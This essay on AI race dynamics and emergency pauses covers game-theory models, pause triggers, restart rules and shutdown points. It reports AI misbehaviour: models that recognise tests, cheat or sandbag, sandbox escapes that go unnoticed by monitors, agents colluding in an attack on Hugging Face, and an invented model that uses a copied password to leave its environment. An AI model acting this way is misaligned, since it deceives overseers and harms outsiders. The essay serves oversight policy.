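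In this model, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.4 takes 80% of full precautions, but one with a lead of 0.1 takes only 20%.

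### More rivals and closer watching

Later models mostly confirm that more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divide a fixed pool of resources among more and more firms and find that a growing share goes to speed instead of safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe and would lose its chance of winning.

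Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competing companies to the previous section's 18-month scenario. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan also calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Three companies under a common rule would accept a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a company choosing alone would want a cut of 8.3 points, about 33 times as much. Of that 8.3, 0.25 points reflect the cost of waiting for profits, 0.5 arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the other 7.5 come from the fear that a rival will win the market.

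Gan set the strength of that fear so that the companies in the model would put half their compute into capability research. The figure of 33 follows from this assumption about how hard companies race, which nobody has measured. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a company choosing alone would require about seven times as much safety per month as a common rule would.

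The claim that knowing rivals' progress is dangerous has held up less well. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that making capabilities public lowers the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that openness helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only push it to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any time, so each can respond if it sees the other speeding up, and the prospect of that response keeps both slow. If firms can hide their progress for longer before release, they gain more from cheating and restraint is harder to sustain. A programme that uses its best models internally for months without its rivals' knowledge therefore makes it harder for those rivals to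 decide to pause.

### When one developer slows down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If that danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, perpetual racing is not stable, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, much as in the assurance game.

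In their example from the middle range, the leader has just reached the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. The leader slows to the speed at which safety advances, and the rival catches up. If the rival then races on, the leader's future profits are worth 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had never slowed. Their formulas give 0.370 if the rival slows too. The leader would therefore gain about 7% or lose about 1.5% by slowing, which is worthwhile if it sees more than a 17% chance that the rival will slow too. The loss is small because the leader had only a small lead to give up and starts racing again as soon as the rival draws level.

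According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that a firm's competitors should slow down if it can convincingly commit to caution. But in Gan's results, if one of three companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three made the same cut. If the prize for winning is smaller, rivals may even speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

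Explaining a pause could also make a laboratory lose more ground to its rivals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability so that others can defend against it. A competitor learns about the danger, but also that the laboratory has probably made progress. The competitor will sometimes speed up if such findings are a strong enough sign of an advance and it can still match that advance. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold their findings more often. A leading laboratory would send much the same signal if it announced that it had stopped because its new model was dangerous.

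Ding's main example is Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Public records do not show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum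 was 90% than when it was 60%. They responded more to their opponent, and the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times higher after the opponent had made one than after a safe one.

Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned either comparison in advance. Their volunteers risked only their own winnings, while a careless AGI developer puts everyone at risk.

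### Spending a lead

Consider a programme that is nine months ahead of its only serious rival and pauses for four months. If the rival advances at the pace the leader once kept, it gains four months and the leader has five left. But a shortage of chips might slow the rival down, and copying might speed it up. Let r be the rival's pace compared with the leader's past pace, and let j be any sudden gain in months, for instance from a theft. After a pause of T months, a lead of L months has shrunk to

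L − rT − j

The values of r and j below are made up.

| Rival's situation | r | j | Lead after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of chips | 0.75 | 0 | 6 months |
| Keeps the leader's past pace | 1 | 0 | 5 months |
| Copies the leader's methods | 1.5 | 0 | 3 months |
| Copies, and steals a model | 1.5 | 3 | none |

Leaders who want to restart at least two months ahead can pause for up to (L − j − 2)/r months. This gives them seven months if the rival keeps to its past pace, but less than five if it copies. If the rival copies and also gains three months by theft, they have less than three.

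A faster rival keeps gaining on the leader after the pause ends. At r = 1.5 it gains half a month every month, so the leader's remaining three-month lead lasts six more months, and the rival draws level ten months after the pause began. Without a pause, the rival would still have drawn level after 18 months. A programme in this position will lose its lead whether or not it pauses, and it has to decide whether to use some of that lead for safety first.

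A rival could steal the weights of the leader's best model and close most of the gap at once. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Rivals also copy the leader more slowly, mostly without breaking in, by reading published research, hiring staff and using distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If the leader pauses training but keeps selling its most capable model, rivals can still distil it.

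Copying also makes racing ahead less useful. Contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argue that because others copy AI knowledge so quickly, racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. In that case, a pause also slows the rival once it runs out of things to copy. The table assumes that r stays constant, so it probably overstates the loss from a long pause when the rival depends on the leader. Gan considers an extreme case in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead and companies slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, findings leak late and only in part, so companies still have much of their reason to race.

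The value of the lost months depends on how much being first matters. Gan assumes that a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. With a single rival, the leader's chance of winning the market would then be 66% with a nine-month lead, 59% with five months, 56% with three and 50% with no lead. On these assumptions, a four-month pause lowers the leader's chance by between 7 and 16 percentage points, unless the rival is short of chips. If the first company to arrive takes the whole market, even a small remaining lead is enough to win, so losing the last month of the lead matters far more than losing all the earlier months combined.

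### Misjudging the race

All these calculations rely on the leaders' own estimate of their lead, which can be badly wrong. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would do so first. The German army had withdrawn from the work in 1942, after concluding that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at about that time, when he learned that the Germans had given up. Almost everyone else carried on, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. For years the project had had far more time than its leaders believed, and by the time they found out, the work no longer depended on the German threat to keep going.

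A modest error in estimating how likely a rival is to build superintelligence can reverse a decision. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If the true chance that China would build it were 5%, the United States would have mistakenly doubled its own danger from 5% to 10%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

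The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, shows how quickly opinion about a race can swing. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. As the online reference page *Racing Dynamics* notes, the comparison was poor because DeepSeek had matched American models rather than passed them and still depended on American hardware. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown publicly four months earlier.

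Much of the alarm was about cost. The widely quoted figure of less than $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. R1 was still good evidence that export controls had not stopped Chinese developers from staying close to American ones, though not that the United States had fallen behind. People who had assumed an American lead of several years were right to change their minds.

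Leaders can also overestimate their lead. A programme that believes it is nine months ahead when it is really three will be a month behind after a four-month pause, even if the rival copies nothing. Estimates of the Chinese lag vary so widely that either mistake is possible now. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a government project a specialised division to track adversaries' progress. The division would need to report how uncertain its estimates are. It would also need to look for signs that a rival has slowed down as well as sped up, because reporting only threats would push the project towards racing.

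### Pulling rivals towards caution

So far rivals have made caution a greater disadvantage. Amodei argues that competition can also spread caution through a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it works and so puts pressure on others to match it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Competitors can adopt the safety methods the company publishes, and the risk analyses it shares can help the public oversee the industry.

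The pressure comes partly from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they happen quietly, but he bases this on his own experience rather than measurement.

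He also concedes that although the method works best for the leading company, which has more influence over others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals have to move faster to keep up, and they learn from what the leader releases. He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is acting responsibly and that both are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported his warning about extinction and said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believes it is trying its best.

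The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives Amodei some support, since players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it. But a practice spreads most easily if companies give up little by adopting it, and a company that slows down gives up some of its lead. In Gan's model, even a demanding practice has a limited effect if companies remain free to choose their speed. When all three companies raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If they did the same amount of safety research under a common limit on speed, the chance would fall to 4%.

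## What should trigger an emergency pause, and who may order it?

Leaders who fear a rival will be tempted to explain away signs of danger, so they need to settle in advance what evidence should stop the programme, who may act on it, and what must happen before work resumes. Existing rules leave most of this open. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven impose binding duties to stop, and none fully sets out when a stopped system may start again.

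In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a state-run AGI programme, any technician or the President can halt a training run, but restarting it takes a formal argument that it is safe and the agreement of a board of experts. Nobody has tried the plan as a whole, though she takes parts of it from factories, airlines, nuclear regulation and intelligence work.

### What staff must report

Technical staff work directly with the models, so they will usually see trouble first. Hastings-Woodhouse would require them to report at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, and each time effective compute grows by a set factor. They would report immediately if a model showed any capability on a list drawn up in advance. The reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team.

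Effective compute is compute adjusted for improvements in method. A run with twice the compute of another and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. This measure accounts for cases like DeepSeek's V3, which beat GPT-4 with less compute.

The increase in effective compute that triggers a test determines how often the board receives a report. In 2025, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, a project would produce six reports under OpenAI's rule and two under Google DeepMind's. The list of capabilities covers cases where a model gains an ability unexpectedly, since developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do.

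Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a set of risk thresholds above those that trigger a report, with a significant buffer between the two sets. At the higher thresholds, work must halt until staff have put effective protections in place. She does not say how wide the buffer should be, but it has to cover whatever the programme gains before anyone can act. At the usual rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a leading programme gains 3.5 points between quarterly reports and more than a point in each further month that officials take to respond. If officials needed one month to respond and wanted to pause at 180, they would have to set the reporting threshold at about 175, or at a lower score if progress sped up. The index measures general ability rather than danger, but the same arithmetic applies to any scale of dangerous capability.

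Pause thresholds are harder to write. Many tests only check that a model is well short of danger, for example that it gives no more help with weapons than existing resources do. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes "limit evals", which test for the dangerous capability itself, such as guiding an amateur through the whole process of designing and deploying a bioweapon. These would be expensive, so a project could start with simpler tests and cautious thresholds. If it became clear that researchers could not develop reliable tests in time, she would treat that as a reason to pause.

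### A halt ordered by a technician

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any technician, however junior, may halt a training run at once if they suspect an extreme and imminent danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate its supervisors. The technician asks a designated contact, the only other person needed to carry out the order. Senior staff take turns as the contact and do not interact with the model while on duty, since a model able to manipulate people might persuade them not to stop it.

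Within an hour of the pause starting, the technician sends a written justification to the auditors and the risk monitoring team. If they find the threat credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch hear about it within several more hours. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board decides any case that staff cannot resolve.

Relying on one contact keeps the chain short, but the whole procedure fails if that person hesitates or doesn't answer. The contact should therefore check who is calling and which run they mean, but not whether the pause is warranted. A project would also need a deputy on duty.

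News of the halt has to reach leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse's model is CRITIC, a system that US agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. According to a declassified CIA report that she cites, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. In 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, and the National Security Agency sent it to all recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes, and an AGI project could hold similar drills. Even when a message arrives quickly, the recipients need time to read it, consult others and decide, which is a good reason to let technicians halt before they report.

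### A halt ordered by the President

Leaders may learn of dangers that technicians cannot see, such as a diplomatic crisis with a rival state alarmed by American progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the President order an immediate halt without anyone else's approval. For security, the data centre would have no connection to outside networks, so nobody could shut it down remotely. The President would therefore have to act through the same contact as the technicians.

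She does not ask the President for a justification within the hour, but a dispute in June 2026, which Perez recounts, suggests that government orders need one too. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. After training a filter that blocked the method, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

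The two sides disagreed about what evidence was enough and who should make the final decision on safety. The same disagreements could arise inside a state programme. Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board to technical safety, so it is unclear who could lift a halt the President ordered for diplomatic reasons.

### What a restart requires

Before training resumes, the technical teams must give the board a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a simple majority for reversible decisions, such as changing the reporting rules, and a supermajority for those that may be irreversible, such as resuming a run after a pause.

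She models the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety. The President appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The government may reject its recommendations, but an act of Congress would make the AGI board's decisions binding. On a board of five, a two-thirds majority means four votes, so two sceptics could keep a run halted.

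The plan does not make clear whether a paused run should resume or stay off when the board deadlocks. Requiring ever more senior approval for a longer pause implies that a pause lapses if nobody approves it, while requiring a supermajority for a restart implies that the run stays off until enough members agree. If the board votes three to two to restart, the first rule lets the run resume and the second keeps it halted. The supermajority requirement would offer little protection unless it took precedence. But a false alarm that staff clear up in twenty minutes should not have to wait for the board. A workable version would let senior staff end a short halt once they had resolved the concern, and would keep the run off if the board deadlocked on a case that reached it.

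The board would apply the same standard to each model at four checkpoints: before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal deployment, and before staff widen the model's permissions. The checkpoints come this early because risks can emerge during development, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

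Anthropic has already tried a checkpoint of this kind, holding a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. A day was too short to test how the model behaved on long tasks across a network. The institute wants developers to expand use in stages and reauthorise it repeatedly. In a state programme, the board would likewise need the power to withdraw its approval as well as grant it.

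Restarting is easier when the conditions are concrete. During one of the AI Security Institute's own tests of hacking ability, agents took sustained action against real people outside the task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that the institute paused its riskiest tests and said that, before restarting, it would tighten limits on internet access, introduce live monitoring, and review how it designs the tests. It announced on 1 October that it had made these changes and could resume most of the work. Staff could carry out each change and check that it was done, whereas a condition such as "the model is now safe" is much harder to check.

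### An imagined emergency

The following night is invented, as are the project and the model. The deadlines follow Hastings-Woodhouse's plan where she gives them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | A junior engineer sees that a model in post-training has copied a password during a coding exercise and used it to reach a machine outside its training environment. She can't tell whether the exercise was faulty or the model was trying to get out. |
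| 02:14 | She rings the contact and asks for a halt. He confirms her identity and the name of the run. He does not ask her to prove her case. |
| 02:20 | The run stops. Staff save the latest copy of the model and the records of the exercise. An alert goes to the auditors, the risk monitoring team and the project's leaders at the same time. |
| 03:05 | The engineer and her supervisor send their justification. It covers what the model did and what they still don't know. |
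| 04:30 | The risk monitoring team finds the same behaviour in eleven earlier exercises and judges the threat credible. A manager suggests training the model not to do it and restarting by breakfast. The auditors object that the model might only learn to hide it. |
| 06:00 | The board and the designated official in the executive branch receive the evidence. |
| 09:00 | The board meets. One member says that the nearest rival is four months behind. The chair replies that this has no bearing on whether the model is safe. |
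| 11:30 | Three of the five members vote to restart under closer monitoring. A restart needs four votes, so the run stays off. |
| Three weeks later | The technical teams have found the cause and changed the training. They present a safety case, and the board votes again. |

The engineer stopped the run ten minutes after the first sign of trouble and did not have to be certain of anything to do so. The difficult decisions all came later and were about the restart.

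The halt also covered only the training run, so any earlier version of the model already in use elsewhere in the project would have kept running. Hastings-Woodhouse would require every safety case to include an emergency plan for dangers that emerge after internal deployment. Perez finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

### False alarms and sabotage

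When many people can halt a run, some will do so by mistake. Toyota accepts this in its factories. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that anyone on a Toyota production line who suspects a threat to quality or safety can pull an "Andon cable", which stops production while staff deal with the problem. A brief stop costs less than building the same fault into hundreds of cars. A brief stop in a training run also loses little work, because staff can resume from the last saved copy.

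A one-hour halt uses up about one part in 6,500 of a nine-month lead. Even a three-hour false alarm every week would take up less than 2% of the running time, and only a programme with almost no lead would be unable to absorb that loss.

An opponent of the project might also raise alarms in bad faith. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the damage to be limited because a pause needs senior approval to continue past the first hour. A saboteur who stopped the run for an hour every day would slow it by about 4%, and would soon be caught because they would have to justify the pause each day. Someone who forged convincing evidence could do more harm, since that pause might last for weeks.

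Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a stricter rule, under which technicians could only request a pause and the auditors or the risk monitoring team would have to review the request quickly. Whether that is safe depends on how fast a danger could become irreversible. If it would take days, a half-hour review adds little risk. But some researchers think an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, which makes letting any staff member order an immediate pause the most cautious policy. The case for that policy seems strong, since a short false alarm does little harm.

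It is weaker for models that people already rely on. Perez notes that suddenly stopping an escalator can injure its riders, and that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the leak that operators want to prevent. Switching off a model that is defending a computer network could also do harm. A project might leave that decision to more senior staff, or prepare a way to shut the model down in stages.

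### People who could stop a run but don't

Failure to call for a pause may be a bigger problem than false alarms. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Such cases are rare, and bystanders usually do intervene in public conflicts. But here the danger was obvious, and pressing the button took no expertise or permission. A warning sign in a training run would be much easier to dismiss, and the technician who saw it would be risking a career by raising the alarm.

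After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines adopted Crew Resource Management, which includes assertiveness training for junior crew. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence from simulations and real flights that poor communication, particularly from juniors to their seniors, often causes accidents. An AGI project would need similar training, and its senior staff would have to practise being overruled. She expects that, without protections, a project's incentives will favour those who make the least cautious judgements.

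Rules against retaliation are part of the answer. In construction and manufacturing, stop-work authority lets employees refuse hazardous work without punishment. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task if they reasonably fear serious injury or death. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, this right covers only the worker's own duties. A technician who halts an AGI run stops everyone's work, mostly to protect people outside the building, so the project would need its own rule against retaliation.

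Some concerns are too gradual or too disputed for an emergency call. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a process from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and oversees American nuclear plants. Commission staff can file a "differing professional opinion" about, for instance, a possible safety failure at a plant. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews it, and the employee can appeal. The process has to settle the dissent, whereas many agencies only have to receive one. In her version, a surrogate could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous, since fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels.

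Current law may not protect an AI technician who speaks out. The statute for government contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believes their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified under rules he had fixed beforehand. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been feasible, someone usually had the practical means to intervene in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, but nobody had clear authority; in cases involving robots, vehicles and AI agents, the technical means were mostly missing. Giving technicians the authority to stop a system would do little if the programme had not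 also built the means to stop it.

### A board that fears losing

A board with full authority could still use it badly, because its members would be working for a project meant to reach AGI first and would hear constantly about rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to limit this pressure by confining members to technical safety and leaving diplomacy and strategy to others. She concedes that worry about competitors could still affect how much risk they accept, even without their noticing. Inconclusive tests would make this worse, because members could interpret them to suit the schedule.

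The supermajority helps only if members make different mistakes. Suppose a restart would be unsafe and each of five members independently has a 30% chance of wrongly voting for it. The restart would pass 16% of the time under a simple majority, but only 3% of the time if four votes were required. Now suppose news of a rival's breakthrough has frightened all five, and each has a 90% chance of voting to restart. The restart would then pass 99% of the time under a simple majority and 92% of the time under the four-vote rule.

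The choice of members matters more. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew these ideas tended to see more danger. A President in a hurry could therefore pick distinguished researchers who had never studied the problem, and the limit on members from one party would not prevent this. She suggests judging candidates specifically on their knowledge of catastrophic risk.

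Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate the danger from those who decide what to do about it. In a 1983 report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, the US National Research Council warned that mixing the two tasks can distort how people see a risk. The council did not recommend separate staff, because they might communicate less well. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify a separate team, which would estimate the probability of each catastrophic outcome before every checkpoint. If the board had set a limit on acceptable risk before the race became close, members who wanted to go ahead despite a higher estimate would have to change that limit openly. They would still fear losing, but they could no longer present that fear as a judgement about safety.

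### Models that recognise tests

A risk threshold works only if tests show what a model can do and how it will behave. A model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in normal use. Models now check whether they are being tested almost routinely. In one UK AI Security Institute test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

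Models do not always disclose that they have noticed a test. In the institute's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The 80% and the 96% are not directly comparable, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't.

A threshold should depend on whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic does not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

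In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative and come from a single task. But if a project had set its pause threshold at 20%, Fable 5.2 would have triggered a pause only without the line.

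Models can also mistake real targets for part of a test. In the incident that led the AI Security Institute to pause its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

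A failed test is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a passed test is that it is safe. A project can reasonably pause because a model behaved dangerously in one test, but it should not restart only because the model behaved well in a later one. To restart, it also needs evidence from ordinary work, including technicians' reports and records of what models do when deployed internally.

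That evidence is getting harder to collect. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which monitors can read. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take about six minutes.

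### Safety cases that nobody can write yet

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea of a safety case from industries that can quantify their risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet give such a figure for an AI more capable than today's. A project would need about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a failure to show, by testing alone and with 95% confidence, that a model fails in fewer than one task in 10,000. Running that many is feasible, but the result means little if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

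Researchers could try to avoid this problem by understanding the model's internals well enough to predict its behaviour, or by proving mathematically that it is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions both but accepts that full safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible and that nobody knows how long the necessary research will take. She still wants the project to hold strictly to the standard, and concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary".

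Requiring a safety case before pretraining could make a pause the programme's normal state. If nobody could write a safety case for the next large model, the board would have to refuse permission to train it, and the pause would last until the science improved. A programme with a lead of a few months would probably lose it, and its leaders would then be under great pressure to accept a weaker argument as a safety case.

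The board could ease the problem by approving internal use for some purposes and not others, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. A team that cannot show that a model is safe in general might still be able to show that it can do little harm if it works only on safety research, in a closed environment with no internet access. This argument depends on the barriers around the model, so it can succeed even if nobody knows the model's goals.

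The barriers around a model then have to hold. The AI Security Institute asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a version without its usual safeguards, but it still refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, which suggests that a safety case based on strong barriers is more credible than one based on a monitor alone.

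For some steps, even a narrow case will be impossible to make, but the board may still want to go ahead because it believes a less careful rival is about to overtake. It should then have to record the decision as an exception, along with the risk monitoring team's estimate of the danger. Otherwise, if no harm follows, the next board may take that as proof that the step was safe.

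## What has to be switched off, and can a government force it?

An order to stop is useful only if someone can carry it out. Staff can halt a single training run in minutes with little damage. Shutting down a model is harder once people depend on it for their work, and harder still once customers use it or copies spread. Beyond a certain point, neither the developer nor a government may be able to shut it down.

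### A training run

Staff can end a training run with a command, and if the software doesn't respond, they can cut the power. A halt loses only the computation done since the model was last saved.

Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and saves a copy of the model every hour. Stopping it wastes at most $100,000 of work. Leaving the chips idle costs about $17 million a week, but the programme can avoid most of this by using them for other work, such as safety research.

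The loss is greater if the fault is older than the last saved copy. If a model begins to cheat on its exercises in the second week and staff notice in the sixth, they have to go back four weeks to find a sound copy, which wastes about $67 million of computation. Staff therefore need to keep old copies and records of when a behaviour first appeared.

Halting a training run also means guarding the saved copies of the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that developers normally train a frontier model as many instances on different chips and save numerous copies along the way. If the partly trained model is already dangerous, those copies are still dangerous after the run stops.

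### Agents at work inside the organisation

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The model only produces text, and the program turns that text into action, for instance by sending an email or running code. Perez points out that, because of this division, conventional measures such as revoking a password or cutting a connection can stop an agent whatever the model produces. He identifies six places to intervene.

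| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may carry on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Organisation using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| Server running the agent's program | Organisation using the agent, or a cloud company | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
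| Servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with earlier requests still pending |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Anything the agent has started on other machines |

Halting the agent at any of these places does not take back a message or payment it has already sent. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that investigators need.

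An AI company that runs its own agents controls several of these places at once, so it should be able to stop the agents more easily than its customers could. But it has to know what is running. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's defenders stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

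A company can prepare by keeping a register of all its agents and giving each one its own credentials, which staff can revoke from one place. It also needs a list of each agent's pending jobs, so that staff can cancel them.

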